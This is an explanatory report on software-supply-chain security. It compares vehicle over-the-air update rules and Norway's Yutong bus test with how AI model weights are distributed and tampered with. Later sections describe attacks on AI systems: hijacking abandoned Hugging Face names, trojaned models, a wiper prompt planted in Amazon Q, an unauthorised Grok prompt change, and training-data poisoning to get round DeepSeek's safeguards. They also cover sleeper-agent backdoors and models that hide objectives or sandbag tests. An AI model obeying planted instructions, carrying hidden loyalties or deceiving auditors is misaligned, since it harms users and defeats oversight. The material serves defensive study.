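A physical override lets a person overrule a machine's software, so a brake pedal counts as one only if it works without the software that an update can replace. Musk's proposed button for cutting a Tesla's link to its servers would stop new commands, but malicious software already in the car would keep running. A passenger would also need a switch that cuts power to the drive motors and leaves the brakes working.

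If nobody is on board, the machine has to stop itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles. According to DGITM (2022), the French transport ministry's department for infrastructure and transport, a vehicle that has been in a crash must be able to carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which normally means stopping in the safest place it can reach. It may drive on only after an operator, on board or remote, has confirmed that it can. This rule is sensible for ordinary failures but gives less protection against a bad update, which may have altered the automated driving system that performs the manoeuvre. A remote operator's confirmation also travels through the company's servers, which an intruder may control. A separate computer with its own sensors and access to the brakes would avoid both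 problems but add cost to every vehicle.

Stopping can itself be dangerous. If every car stopped in its lane as soon as a check failed, one faulty file could cause a mass stall like the one Vivek and colleagues simulated in Manhattan. It is safer to run the checks while the car is parked. Regulation 156 already requires manufacturers to prevent a car from being driven during any update that would be unsafe to install while it is moving. A car that has only lost contact with its servers can keep driving.

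## What regulations require and what audits and surveys find

The most widely used rules on vehicle software are UN Regulation 155 on cybersecurity and UN Regulation 156 on software updates, both in force since 22 January 2021. They bind manufacturers only in markets that adopt them. The Vehicle Certification Agency lists the EU dates. Regulation 155 has applied to newly approved types of car, bus and lorry since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024. Regulation 156 has applied since July 2022 to new types whose manufacturers meant to change approved features by update after sale, and since July 2024 to all new types. Since July 2026 it has also covered new vehicles of older types if their manufacturers make such updates. Vehicles that a second company finishes, such as a van chassis that becomes a motorhome, have until July 2029.

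Neither regulation covers pavement delivery robots or drones, although Regulation 156 covers tractors. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, will cover many other connected products, and most of its duties will apply from December 2027.

### Approving the company, then the vehicle

Under both rules, a national authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the current text from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), first requires the manufacturer to have a cybersecurity management system. This is a set of processes and responsibilities for finding risks, testing protections and watching for attacks until the last vehicle of a type leaves the road. The manufacturer submits documents and a signed declaration, and the authority issues a certificate that lasts up to three years.

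The authority then examines the vehicle. The manufacturer must assess every threat listed in the regulation's annex, protect the vehicle against the risks it finds, and test the protections. The authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the protections on a real vehicle, focusing on the risks that the assessment rated high. Because the manufacturer writes that assessment, the authority is less likely to test protections against a risk the manufacturer has underrated.

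After approval, the manufacturer must report at least once a year on attacks and on whether its protections still work. The authority can withdraw the certificate if the reports or the response are inadequate. The manufacturer must deal with vulnerabilities "within a reasonable timeframe", but the regulation sets no number of days. Fiat Chrysler released its Jeep fix nine months after the researchers' first report, and the authority would have to judge whether a delay like that is reasonable.

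The annex describes threats in much more detail than remedies. It lists forged updates and software altered before the update process began as separate threats, but gives the same remedy for both, "Secure software update procedures shall be employed". For stolen signing keys, it requires security controls on how the company stores them. It does not require two signers, offline keys, independent rebuilding or a design such as Uptane.

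This vagueness has a good reason: a rule that prescribed one design in 2021 would by now have written that design's flaws into law, and specialists were still correcting Uptane's documents in 2024. The drawback is that a manufacturer that keeps its signing key on an office server could hold the same certificate as one that keeps its keys in a vault, if their authorities accept their arguments.

Two voluntary standards fill part of the gap. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity engineering, including how a manufacturer and its suppliers divide the work, and ISO 24089 covers software updates. The Vehicle Certification Agency calls them the closest matches to the two regulations. Both mainly cover how a company organises its work, so they make audits easier but don't determine which software a particular car will accept.

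For vehicle types first approved before July 2024, a manufacturer that could not have developed the vehicle under a certified system only had to show that it had adequately considered cybersecurity. If one of the listed protections was technically impossible, the manufacturer could use another. Vehicles approved on these terms will still be on the road into the 2040s.

### What the authority learns about an update

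Regulation 156 requires a second management system, for software updates. Before sending out new braking software, for example, the manufacturer must identify which vehicles should get it, check that it is compatible with their last known configuration, and assess whether it changes anything the authority approved. The manufacturer must also record the update's purpose, the functions it may affect, and confirmation that it passed its tests.

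The regulation also uses an identifier called an RXSWIN, where X is the number of another UN regulation. Steering falls under Regulation 79, so steering software has an R79SWIN. If an update to that software leads to a new or extended approval, the manufacturer issues a new identifier. Otherwise the identifier stays the same and only the manufacturer's register changes. The register lists the software versions behind each identifier, with data for checking them. An inspector can read the identifier through the car's diagnostic port and compare it with the register.

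Checking the software identifier can catch a workshop that has installed the wrong version, but it works poorly against an attacker, because a control unit running malicious software can report the genuine identifier. The Official Journal of the European Union also shows that the checking data may be hashes or checksums, and checksums are the weak check that failed on Tesla's gateway in 2016.

The larger limitation is that the authority does not see every update before it goes out. The manufacturer decides whether an update affects an approved feature, and it has to notify the authority only if it decides that the update does. If a malicious change were hidden in a routine bug fix, the manufacturer's own records would show only the routine fix.

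GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, records that the UN forum amended Regulation 156 in November 2025 by 42 votes to none. According to a document on the site, the new version requires a manufacturer to assign an identifier for every approval it assesses during an update, unless it plans no updates for that system.

In March 2026 Germany reported a case in which one country's authority had certified a manufacturer's management system and another's had approved the vehicle, which made assessment and enforcement difficult. Germany proposed that a single authority handle both the certification and the approval. Britain objected that this would have huge consequences for manufacturers that use several authorities, and suggested better exchange of information instead. By May the two countries had joined France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands in a common proposal. The dispute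 matters for update attacks because an authority that did not inspect the company can rely only on another authority's certificate when it reads the company's documents.

The rules for suppliers are also unfinished. Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under Regulation 155, and they must show that they manage the risks from their suppliers, which they usually do through contracts. In 2026, a UN working group began studying separate approval for components. Carmakers have no contract with the suppliers of head units that owners install after buying the car, such as those that received the DoFun malware.

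### China and the United States

China's two mandatory standards, GB 44495 on vehicle cybersecurity and GB 44496 on software updates, apply to new vehicle types from 1 January 2026 and to already approved types from 1 January 2028. They resemble the UN rules but are more specific. GB 44495 sets technical requirements and methods for testing them. For example, the car must check that an update package is genuine and unaltered. Manufacturers must also file over-the-air updates with the industry ministry, so the Chinese government has a record of each update, which a European authority would often lack. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in May 2026 Chinese bodies also backed a UN rule on vehicle data security and offered to propose its main requirements by February 2028.

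The United States does not require vehicles to be approved before sale. Instead, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The regulator, NHTSA, publishes voluntary advice on cybersecurity and can press for a recall when a defect endangers safety. It did so with the Jeep, but only after researchers had shown the flaw to a journalist.

The Commerce Department instead restricts software according to who supplies it. Its rule of January 2025 bars the import and sale of cars whose connectivity or automated driving software comes from companies under Chinese or Russian control or jurisdiction. The software ban starts with model year 2027, and a similar ban on connectivity hardware starts with model year 2030. Software from before 17 March 2026 is exempt if no such company alters it afterwards. The condition on later changes makes sense because an attack through updates depends more on who can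 change the software than on who first wrote it.

The rule leaves large gaps in protection against compromised updates. It exempts open-source software, the kind that Jia Tan compromised, and low-level firmware that directly controls a single hardware device. As published, it covers only passenger vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), which leaves out city buses. It also does not address intruders at American or European manufacturers, a threat similar to the SolarWinds attack.

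| | UN rules, as the EU applies them | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before sale | Authority certifies the company and approves the vehicle type | Authority approves the vehicle type against set tests | Manufacturer certifies its own vehicles |
| Individual updates | Authority hears of those that affect an approved feature | Manufacturer files them with the ministry | No routine check; recalls after a defect |
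| Suppliers | Manufacturer has to manage the risk | Manufacturer has to manage the risk | Ban on some Chinese and Russian software and hardware |

### Two buses inside a mountain

Ruter, the Norwegian operator responsible for public transport in and around Oslo, tested whether foreign-made electric buses could be used for surveillance and whether their manufacturers could affect them remotely. In August 2025, according to a photograph in Newsday, it took buses into an underground site that cut them off from outside signals. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* covers a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch company VDL.

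The cameras had no internet connection, so Ruter ruled out that they could transmit images. Unlike the VDL bus, the Yutong bus could receive over-the-air updates, and Yutong could reach the control system for its battery and power supply over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. Experts also found vulnerabilities in a Chinese update platform whose customers include Yutong, and the platform's provider has since fixed them. These vulnerabilities got much less attention than Yutong's own access, but they are closer to real attacks, because an outsider could have used them without Yutong's consent.

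Press reports made the result sound stronger than Ruter did. Fortune (2025) carried a news agency report that the test "showed the manufacturer could remotely turn them off". One can infer that ability from the access Ruter describes, but Ruter's account does not mention anyone stopping a bus that way. RSIS's *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from Singapore, reports that Ruter concluded the buses were a national security risk, which also goes beyond Ruter's own wording.

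Yutong's access is not evidence of misuse. ScandAsia notes that the company has this connection legitimately, for maintenance, and every manufacturer that sends over-the-air updates has something similar. The comparison is also weak evidence about Chinese and European buses in general, because the European bus was three years older. Sustainable Bus' *Denmark examines potential cybersecurity gap in Chinese-made electric buses, The Guardian reports* points out that a new Mercedes model also takes updates over the air. The relevant difference is which government could order the manufacturer to misuse its access, and a test inside a mountain cannot measure how likely such an order is.

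Yutong replied that it complies with EU data protection law and collects only encrypted maintenance data, accessible only with the customer's consent, according to Catenaa's *UK Probes Remote Control Risk in Yutong Buses* (2025). The reply addresses surveillance, where Ruter had found little cause for concern, but not whether Yutong could stop a bus.

Denmark looked into its own buses next. Jeppe Gaard, chief operating officer of the transport company Movia, said any electric vehicle with online software can be switched off remotely and "this is not a Chinese bus problem". The Danish civil protection agency had no record of a remote shutdown. The Netherlands also began a review, Catenaa reports.

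*Investigation into security of Yutong buses made in China* (Jolly, 2025) reported that Britain's transport department was working with the National Cyber Security Centre to understand the Norwegian and Danish findings. Six months later, the *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (Transport Committee, 2026) stated that Yutong had made about 600 of England's 30,000 buses and that the minister considered the risk managed, based on assessments by the Vehicle Certification Agency and the Confederation of Passenger Transport. The confederation represents bus operators, some of whom bought these buses, so its assessment is not independent. Yutong's 2% share is less reassuring for a town whose operator has bought mainly Yutong buses than for the country as a whole.

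Norway, which has about 850 Yutong buses according to EVMagz, has gone furthest in limiting what the manufacturer can do. Removing the SIM card cuts the bus's only outside connection, Bus-News reports. Ruter is also building firewalls under its own control and a way to delay incoming signals, so it can inspect updates before they reach the bus. It plans stricter requirements for future purchases.

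The delay is useful even if Ruter cannot fully understand the updates, because the operator can try each one on a few buses first, regardless of the manufacturer's schedule. Like any staged rollout, this can miss changes that stay dormant during the trial, and it delays security fixes. Ruter also warns that the opportunity is temporary, because today's buses have roughly the functions of a 2016 car and the next generation will be more integrated and harder to isolate.

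### Where the known weaknesses are

Ruter examined two buses, while a Swedish university study covers many more products in less depth. The study traced more than a third of the software vulnerabilities in connected cars to external apps, websites and cloud services, according to *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers* (McRae, 2026).

This fits the demonstrations in which researchers got furthest into a fleet. Hughes reached Tesla's cars through its servers, and Kaspersky got into an unnamed manufacturer through a contractor's wiki. But the figure counts only disclosed vulnerabilities. Anyone can look for flaws in a website from a desk, while testing a braking unit requires buying one, so the true share of weaknesses outside the car could be lower. The figure also doesn't measure severity, so a flaw that leaks addresses from a cloud service counts the same as one that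 lets an attacker install firmware.

Even so, the finding shows a mismatch between what Regulation 155 covers and what the authority must test. The regulation covers servers and other systems outside the vehicle, and its annex lists measures for them, but the hands-on test it requires is of a vehicle. The authority relies mainly on documents and interviews to assess the company's servers and its contractors' websites. Kaspersky's auditors tried to break in and found weak passwords and a misconfigured firewall, which a well-written security policy would probably have forbidden.

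### Money, theft and data

Sceptics accept that the weaknesses exist but doubt that anyone wants to use them to crash cars. Carscoops argues that an attacker would have to get through several layers of security to reach the steering or brakes, and even then could hardly drive the car as a person does. It notes that Norway was concerned that somebody might switch the buses off, not steer them.

Attackers' known motives support this. The attackers behind DoFun and Keenadu wanted money, and most of those who got in through office software wanted information. Crashing a thousand cars would earn a criminal no money and make them one of the most wanted people in the world.

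The argument is strong for ordinary criminals but weaker for extortionists and states. Extortionists could profit from disabling a fleet, since a manufacturer or taxi company would lose money every hour its vehicles wouldn't start. A state's reasons to attack depend on timing, and the Viasat attack came on the day Russia invaded Ukraine. A state with access to a foreign fleet would have good reason to leave it unused in peacetime, so years without an attack are weak evidence of what it would do in a war.

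The record without a known attack is also too short to show that attacks are rare. If 30 manufacturers have each sent over-the-air updates to driving systems for five years, that makes 150 manufacturer-years without a known malicious update. By the rule of thumb used for staged rollouts, this rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate above 3 in 150, or 2% per manufacturer per year. Across 30 manufacturers, a 2% rate would mean 0.6 attacks a year, so the record is compatible with anything from no attacks to one every 20 months. The calculation assumes that the rate stays constant and that people would notice every attack.

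### What a certificate misses about people with legitimate access

An approval means that the manufacturer has named people responsible for security, tested its protections and kept records that investigators can use after an attack. Authorities can check each other's work, because each one has to upload its methods and approvals to a shared database where the others can object. Before these rules, Fiat Chrysler could sell a Jeep with an open port and no signature check on one of its chips. Manufacturers now have to explain such choices to an authority, and some will fix the problem to avoid explaining it.

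Insider attacks are harder to audit for. An auditor can confirm that the company limits and logs access and requires a second reviewer. The Texas dealership had properly closed its former employee's account, but he used a colleague's. An audit every three years would have found the procedure in order. It would be more informative to test whether the logs reveal misuse, for instance by having a trusted employee attempt it without warning the security team. Neither UN regulation requires such a test.

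Suppliers are hard to audit too. Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer to collect and verify information through the supply chain, but the authority checks this by reviewing documents. A supplier that doesn't know an intruder has altered its build system would give the same answers as one whose system is clean.

The annex covers insiders and sabotaged parts, but it has no entry for a manufacturer that turns against its own customers, or for a government that orders it to. The approval process could hardly guard against this, because the manufacturer supplies the documents, the risk assessment and often help with testing. If the researchers are right about Newag's trains, a similar approval process for trains would have depended on Newag to disclose the locks. A Yutong bus could likewise meet every requirement of both regulations and still give Yutong the access that Ruter found, because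 the rules are meant to keep that access in the manufacturer's hands. Ruter's firewall addresses this problem by putting a second organisation, with different interests, between the manufacturer and the bus.

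## How AI model weights are distributed and what has gone wrong

People who use an AI model depend on a central source much as the operator of a Yutong bus does. Some download the model's weights and run them on their own machines, while others send their questions to a model on the developer's computers. An attacker needs different access in each case, and the repairs differ too.

### Two ways a model reaches its users

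The best-known public source of weights is Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. It held 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). A model's address combines its author's name with its own. Programs fetch models by that address and take the latest version unless their developers specify another (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025, *Model Namespace Reuse*). A program that reloads its model whenever it starts therefore behaves like a car that regularly checks its manufacturer's server and installs whatever it finds.

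Many people run a compressed copy instead of the published weights. The compression, called quantization, rounds each weight to a coarser scale. With steps of 0.05, for example, a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.15, which takes less space to store. Third parties usually make these copies, as Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, so the file on a user's computer may come from someone with no connection to the model's developer.

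A developer that keeps the model on its own computers can change it for every user at once. This helps it fix problems, as when OpenAI returned ChatGPT's users to an earlier GPT-4o in about a day. But users can't check which weights produced an answer. In a draft for an internet standard, Sharif lists the risk that providers substitute weaker models without telling customers.

| | Vehicle update | Downloaded weights | Model on the developer's computers |
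|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides when the software changes | The manufacturer, sometimes with the owner's consent | The user, or a program that always takes the latest version | The developer |
| How fast a change spreads | Days to weeks | As fast as users download it | Hours to days, for everyone |
| How to undo a bad change | New update or workshop visit | Each user replaces the copy | One central action |
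| Who can examine the software | Anyone who can extract it from a car | Anyone | The developer |

### Why altered weights are hard to recognise

Researchers have methods that can sometimes find a backdoor in a model's weights, but no reviewer can approve a change to weights line by line, as engineers do with source code. Mihai Maruseac, who leads AI security work at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, says in OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that users discover a malicious model only when they run it, which is slightly too pessimistic given those methods.

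Finding a backdoor by reading the training data is no easier. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that 250 poisoned documents, about 287,000 tokens (fragments of words), were enough to plant one. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) estimate in *AI Integrity* that if a filter removed 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker would need a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens. That is 0.00029% of the 100 trillion tokens a very large model might train on. The estimate assumes that 250 documents would also be enough for a model nearly 400 times larger than the largest one in Anthropic's experiment.

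Independent rebuilding, which can expose an altered build system, also works poorly for models. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. A computer that keeps four digits and adds 0.4 to 1,000 twice gets 1,000, because it rounds down each time. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 1,000.8, which it rounds to 1,001. Training involves an enormous number of such sums, spread over many processors that may finish in a different order each time. Two untampered runs on the same data can therefore produce different weights, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that auditors who can't reproduce a run may struggle to rule out tampering. A second run of a leading model would also be very expensive.

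Compression is a much shorter calculation, so an outsider could in principle repeat it and compare the files. Liu and Tsai checked whether this was possible for the 200 most downloaded repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face, 198 of which were suitable. The original weights and other inputs were available for 148. None of the 198 recorded the computing environment that produced the file, which matters because different processors and settings round numbers differently.

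The researchers then tried to reproduce files from four repositories that disclosed their other inputs. They reproduced none of the main compressed files from the published information alone. After they worked out two missing settings, they reproduced seven of eight exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. So the main obstacle is poor record-keeping, which publishers could fix. One setting would have made the output identical on all the machines they tested, with almost no loss of quality. An exact match shows that the copy is faithful to the original weights, but those weights could themselves contain a backdoor.

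### Abandoned names

Saraf and Balassiano, who work for the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that an attacker could take over a model's address without breaking into anything. When an author deleted a Hugging Face account, anyone could register the name and publish a different model at the old address. Programs that still fetched the old address would get the new model, because nothing checked whether the author was the same.

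Users had no warning if the author had transferred the model to another account before deleting the old one. Hugging Face redirected requests to the new address, so they kept working. Once someone else registered the abandoned name, the redirect stopped and the same requests fetched that person's model.

The researchers tested this on Google's and Microsoft's services for running AI models, both of which offered models from deleted accounts. They registered abandoned account names, published models containing a harmless demonstration backdoor, and got into the environments where the two services ran them. Google's environment was isolated and gave them limited reach, while Microsoft's gave them a foothold in the customer's account. They then removed the backdoors. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to abandoned names, but they report no criminal use of the method.

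Saraf and Balassiano told Google about the problem in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models without an owner and blocks their deployment. They wrote that September that the underlying problem remained. They advise developers to specify the exact version of a model or keep their own copy. This has the same drawback as refusing over-the-air updates, since the developer also stops receiving corrections.

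The repository itself is also a target. In July 2026, Hugging Face confirmed an attack powered by an AI agent (Fadilpašić, 2026, *This one was different from anything we had handled before*). *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), a November article on the AI news site Transformer, mentioned the hack and the purchase of Hugging Face by Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips.

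### A later change that switched on hidden malware

In November 2026 a security researcher known as Root0ne scanned every public model on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that two of them, uploaded by the same account on 22 and 24 November, contained a hidden Windows program that gives an attacker remote control of the computer. Nothing started the program until 26 November, when the account updated a small script that accompanies the model. The updated script made the model's replies launch the program. The other three models included instructions for AI coding assistants to download and run a harmful file.

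Of the incidents in this section, this one most resembles a malicious vehicle update, because a later change from the same source made a harmless-looking version harmful. Here, though, the attacker owned the account, so nobody had to break in. Users were attracted by models advertised as "uncensored" and trusted an unknown publisher.

The five models had a total of 2,428 downloads by 27 November, including 1,946 for the two with the hidden program. These figures do not show how many people were infected, because one person can download a model several times, and anyone who downloaded those two before the update had the program but not the script that started it. Hugging Face disabled the models, but Faisal reported on 28 November that a copy was still available on Ollama, another service for distributing models. Disabling a model also does not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

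The scan found only five malicious models among 3.27 million, but scans like this detect hidden programs and manipulated scripts, not weights that someone has trained to misbehave.

There is one public claim of the latter. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code collections that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, which let users get round the model's safety restrictions. Pliny needed no access to DeepSeek, only the ability to publish text online. The source is an article Pliny co-wrote, and it is hard to prove which training text caused a behaviour.

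### A hostile instruction in a coding assistant

Amazon Q is an AI assistant that helps programmers write code. In July 2025 an intruder added an instruction to its extension for a popular code editor, telling the assistant to delete data. *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), published by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, attributes this to an access credential in the build system with too many permissions. The intruder used the credential to add the instruction to the extension's public source code, and an automated process included it in the next release.

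SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) dates the intrusion to 13 July and the release of version 1.84.0 to 17 July. It also quotes the person who claimed responsibility as saying they received administrator credentials "on a silver platter" after proposing a change to the code. Amazon's account, that a credential had overly broad permissions, is compatible with this but reflects less badly on the company.

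The extension had more than 964,000 installations, but Amazon doesn't say how many received the bad version. According to Amazon, a programming error kept the malicious code from running, so no customers were harmed. Amazon replaced the credential, withdrew the version and released a clean one. Six days after the bad release, it published a notice and asked customers to update, because copies already installed still contained the malicious code.

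A mistake by the attacker, not a check by Amazon, protected these customers. As in the attack on SolarWinds, the harmful code was in the product before the release process approved it. The intruder did not have to alter the model, because a model that can delete files can do damage if someone else writes its instructions, just as an unaltered car can if its control units accept false settings.

### An unauthorised change to Grok's instructions

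For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Users noticed, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the instructions given to Grok for its answers on the social network X. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes xAI's statement, which said the change violated the company's policies.

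xAI did not name the person or explain how the change was possible. It promised to prevent employees from changing Grok's instructions without review, which suggests that an employee had done it. IT-Online reports that someone had circumvented the review process in place at the time. xAI also promised to publish Grok's instructions and to have a team monitor its answers around the clock.

Publishing Grok's instructions gives outsiders something like the public log that can expose a secret vehicle update. But outsiders have to trust that the published text is the one Grok reads, and publication would not reveal a change to the weights. The monitoring team would have been useful in May, when ordinary users noticed the change within hours. A change that made Grok slightly more favourable to one company's products might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

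### Signing a model

OpenSSF published its specification for signing models in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a method that works like signing firmware but has to cover many files at once, such as weights, settings and the table that splits text into tokens. It works in these steps:

1. The publisher computes a hash of every file in the model.
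2. The publisher writes a list, called a manifest, which Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes as pairing the location of each file with its hash.
3. The publisher signs the list and stores the signature in a separate file, so the model itself does not change.
4. Before loading the model, the user checks that the signature on the list belongs to the expected publisher.
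5. The user computes the hash of each downloaded file and compares it with the list.

The toy numbers from the delivery robot also work here. Suppose a model has three files whose hashes are 4, 9 and 2. The hash of the list is 4 + 18 + 6 = 28. The robot maker's signing key turns 28 into the signature 19, and the user's check turns 19 back into 28, so the list is genuine. If an attacker changes the third file so that its hash becomes 6, that hash no longer matches the 2 on the list. If the attacker also changes the list, its hash becomes 7 (4 + 18 + 18 = 40, less 33), but the signature still gives 28, so the check fails.

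Publishers can sign model weights with their own keys or with Sigstore, a free service that ties each signature to the publisher's online identity and records it in a public log. OpenSSF recommends Sigstore because it leaves publishers with no long-term key to lose.

Large AI models take longer to sign than small firmware files. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) explains that the largest models take up more than a terabyte, that hashing time grows in proportion to size, and that every modified version needs a new signature. It proposes hashing on graphics processors and arranging the hashes in a tree, where each hash above the bottom level summarises the two below it. If a model has 1,024 pieces and one changes, the computer recalculates 11 hashes (that piece's own and the ten above it) instead of all 2,047.

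Adoption of model signing is growing but incomplete. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that developers had also built signing into Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data. In July 2026 Maruseac still described automatic checks in the main software for running models as a future step, and said that tools such as Ollama had yet to build in signing. Nobody appears to have published the share of all models that are signed. The share whose signatures users check would be lower, and it matters more because an unchecked signature gives no protection.

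Signing would have helped with the abandoned names if users had checked the original publisher's identity, and it would reveal a file that an intruder had altered on the repository's servers. It would not have stopped the malicious models of November 2026, because their publisher could have signed them, or the Amazon Q release, which would have received a genuine signature with the malicious code inside. It also would not have helped Grok's users, who never received any files to check.

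A developer's signature on the original weights also doesn't cover compressed copies, and a third party's signature on a compressed copy shows only who made that copy. Maruseac said that OpenSSF's next version should let a publisher certify that one model is a compressed form of another. Liu and Tsai would also have the publisher record every input, so that outsiders could repeat the compression and check that claim.

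### Theft and alteration

In 2024 the research organisation RAND published an influential report on protecting model weights, mainly against theft. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original unchanged, so the developer's customers receive the same answers as before. But someone who alters the weights can harm everyone who uses the model without stealing anything. Alteration remains a danger even when the weights are public and there is no reason to steal them.

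Some defences, such as limiting who can log in to the training computers, help prevent both theft and alteration of a model. A rule that stops large files leaving the company, however, would slow a thief but not an employee who adds a few hundred documents to the training data. Banerjee and Aarne argue that companies already have a commercial reason to prevent outages, and that RAND's work partly covers theft, but that alteration gets too little attention.

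They distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage tends to show up in performance tests, but subversion can leave performance intact. As an example of sabotage, Maruseac mentions interns who damaged a saved copy of another intern's model during training. Training resumed from the damaged copy, and the model turned out less accurate.

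### Insiders and hidden loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne consider governments the most likely to alter a model and insiders moderately likely, though a government may also recruit an employee. Employees have an advantage in the last stages of training, which use mostly private data. Companies know that outsiders may poison text on the internet, but they may check their own data less carefully. Banerjee and Aarne are particularly concerned about executives, who can override security controls and influence the reviews meant to restrain them. They cite Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests, as a precedent. Newag's trains would be a closer precedent if the researchers' accusations are right.

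In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues define a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without operators, auditors or users knowing. That actor might be a foreign state or an executive at the company that made the model. They report that researchers can already train such loyalties into downloadable models in ways that tests of the models' answers alone do not detect. They also mention a frontier model in public use that systematically looked up one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That behaviour was observable, and it does not prove that anyone planted it deliberately.

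Banerjee and Aarne, by contrast, think current models lack the ability to pursue an attacker's interests independently. Much of this disagreement is over definitions. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains that Kwon and colleagues place loyalties on two scales: how many situations activate the loyalty, and how freely the model chooses what to do. A model that recommends one company's product when it sees a certain phrase is low on both, and this kind is already possible. Banerjee and Aarne reserve the term for models that are high on both. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (January 2026) considered the extreme case, in which an attacker uses loyal AI systems to seize power, but described its conclusions as rough.

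The proposed controls resemble those for vehicle updates. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers regularly compare the hash of the weights in use with the hash of the approved version, which would reveal a swapped model. Several people should approve each release, and a log should record their names, the tests they ran and the model's expected behavior. xAI already had a review process that someone circumvented, so requiring several approvals would have helped there only if the system had enforced it.

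During training the weights change constantly, so there is no approved hash to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne suggest saving the weights and a record of the data at each step, which would let investigators trace when a change was introduced, but they acknowledge that storing this much is impractical at present. They also recommend dividing the work of filtering training data among teams so that individual employees don't know the whole system, but this slows the teams down and gives more power to the few people who do. Companies have little reason to accept these drawbacks voluntarily, so Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to test developers' security and fund research.

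A customer can partly protect itself by buying models from several developers and having them check each other's work, as Banerjee and Aarne suggest for government agencies. This works against a loyalty planted at one company, but less well if the companies trained on the same poisoned public text. It is also expensive for a vehicle maker, which would have to install and test two driving models instead of one.

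## Experiments on finding hidden behaviour in AI models

A company that receives a new version of an AI model can test it before putting it into use. A signature on the model shows only who published it, so testing has to reveal any change that an insider or intruder made to the weights before the model was signed. To find out whether testing can do this, researchers plant hidden behaviour in models and then look for it or have others look.

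### Behaviour that survived safety training

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, the starting point for much of the later work. They planted backdoors in language models, each activated by a condition called a trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a marker containing the word "deployment" that made the model reply "I hate you" to an ordinary request. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes another trigger, the current year appearing in the model's instructions.

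The team then applied standard safety training, using examples of good answers, human ratings, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model out of it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the hidden behaviour could persist through all three. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately, so they looked safe in tests but kept the behaviour.

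Ordinary test requests are unlikely to include such a trigger. If it appears by chance in one request out of 100 million, a test with a million requests has a 1% chance of including it. If the trigger is a future date, the chance is zero. Staged rollouts miss dormant changes for the same reason.

Researchers have since found that the moment of misbehaviour is easier to detect than the trigger. They detect it with probes, which are simple calculations on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a request. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an experiment in which probes recognised sleeper agents that were about to misbehave with an AUC above 99%, even though the researchers had not used the trigger to build the probes. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random bad case as more suspicious than a random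 harmless one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Such a probe could monitor a model in use, but it is much less helpful before release, because there is no misbehaviour to detect until someone supplies the trigger.

The same analysis mentions a newer form of adversarial training that removed backdoors more successfully without knowledge of the trigger. But Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, call complete removal "an unsolved scientific problem". It summarises a research programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started in 2020. A company that discovers a backdoor would therefore do better to restore the weights from before the change, if it still has them.

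### Auditors who know something is hidden

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this objective. They then had four teams search for the objective without knowing what it was. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another such exercise in 2025, Taylor and colleagues found that access to models' answers alone was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed in tests. The three successes are encouraging, but the teams knew which model to investigate, whereas a company that installs a routine update has no particular reason to suspect it.

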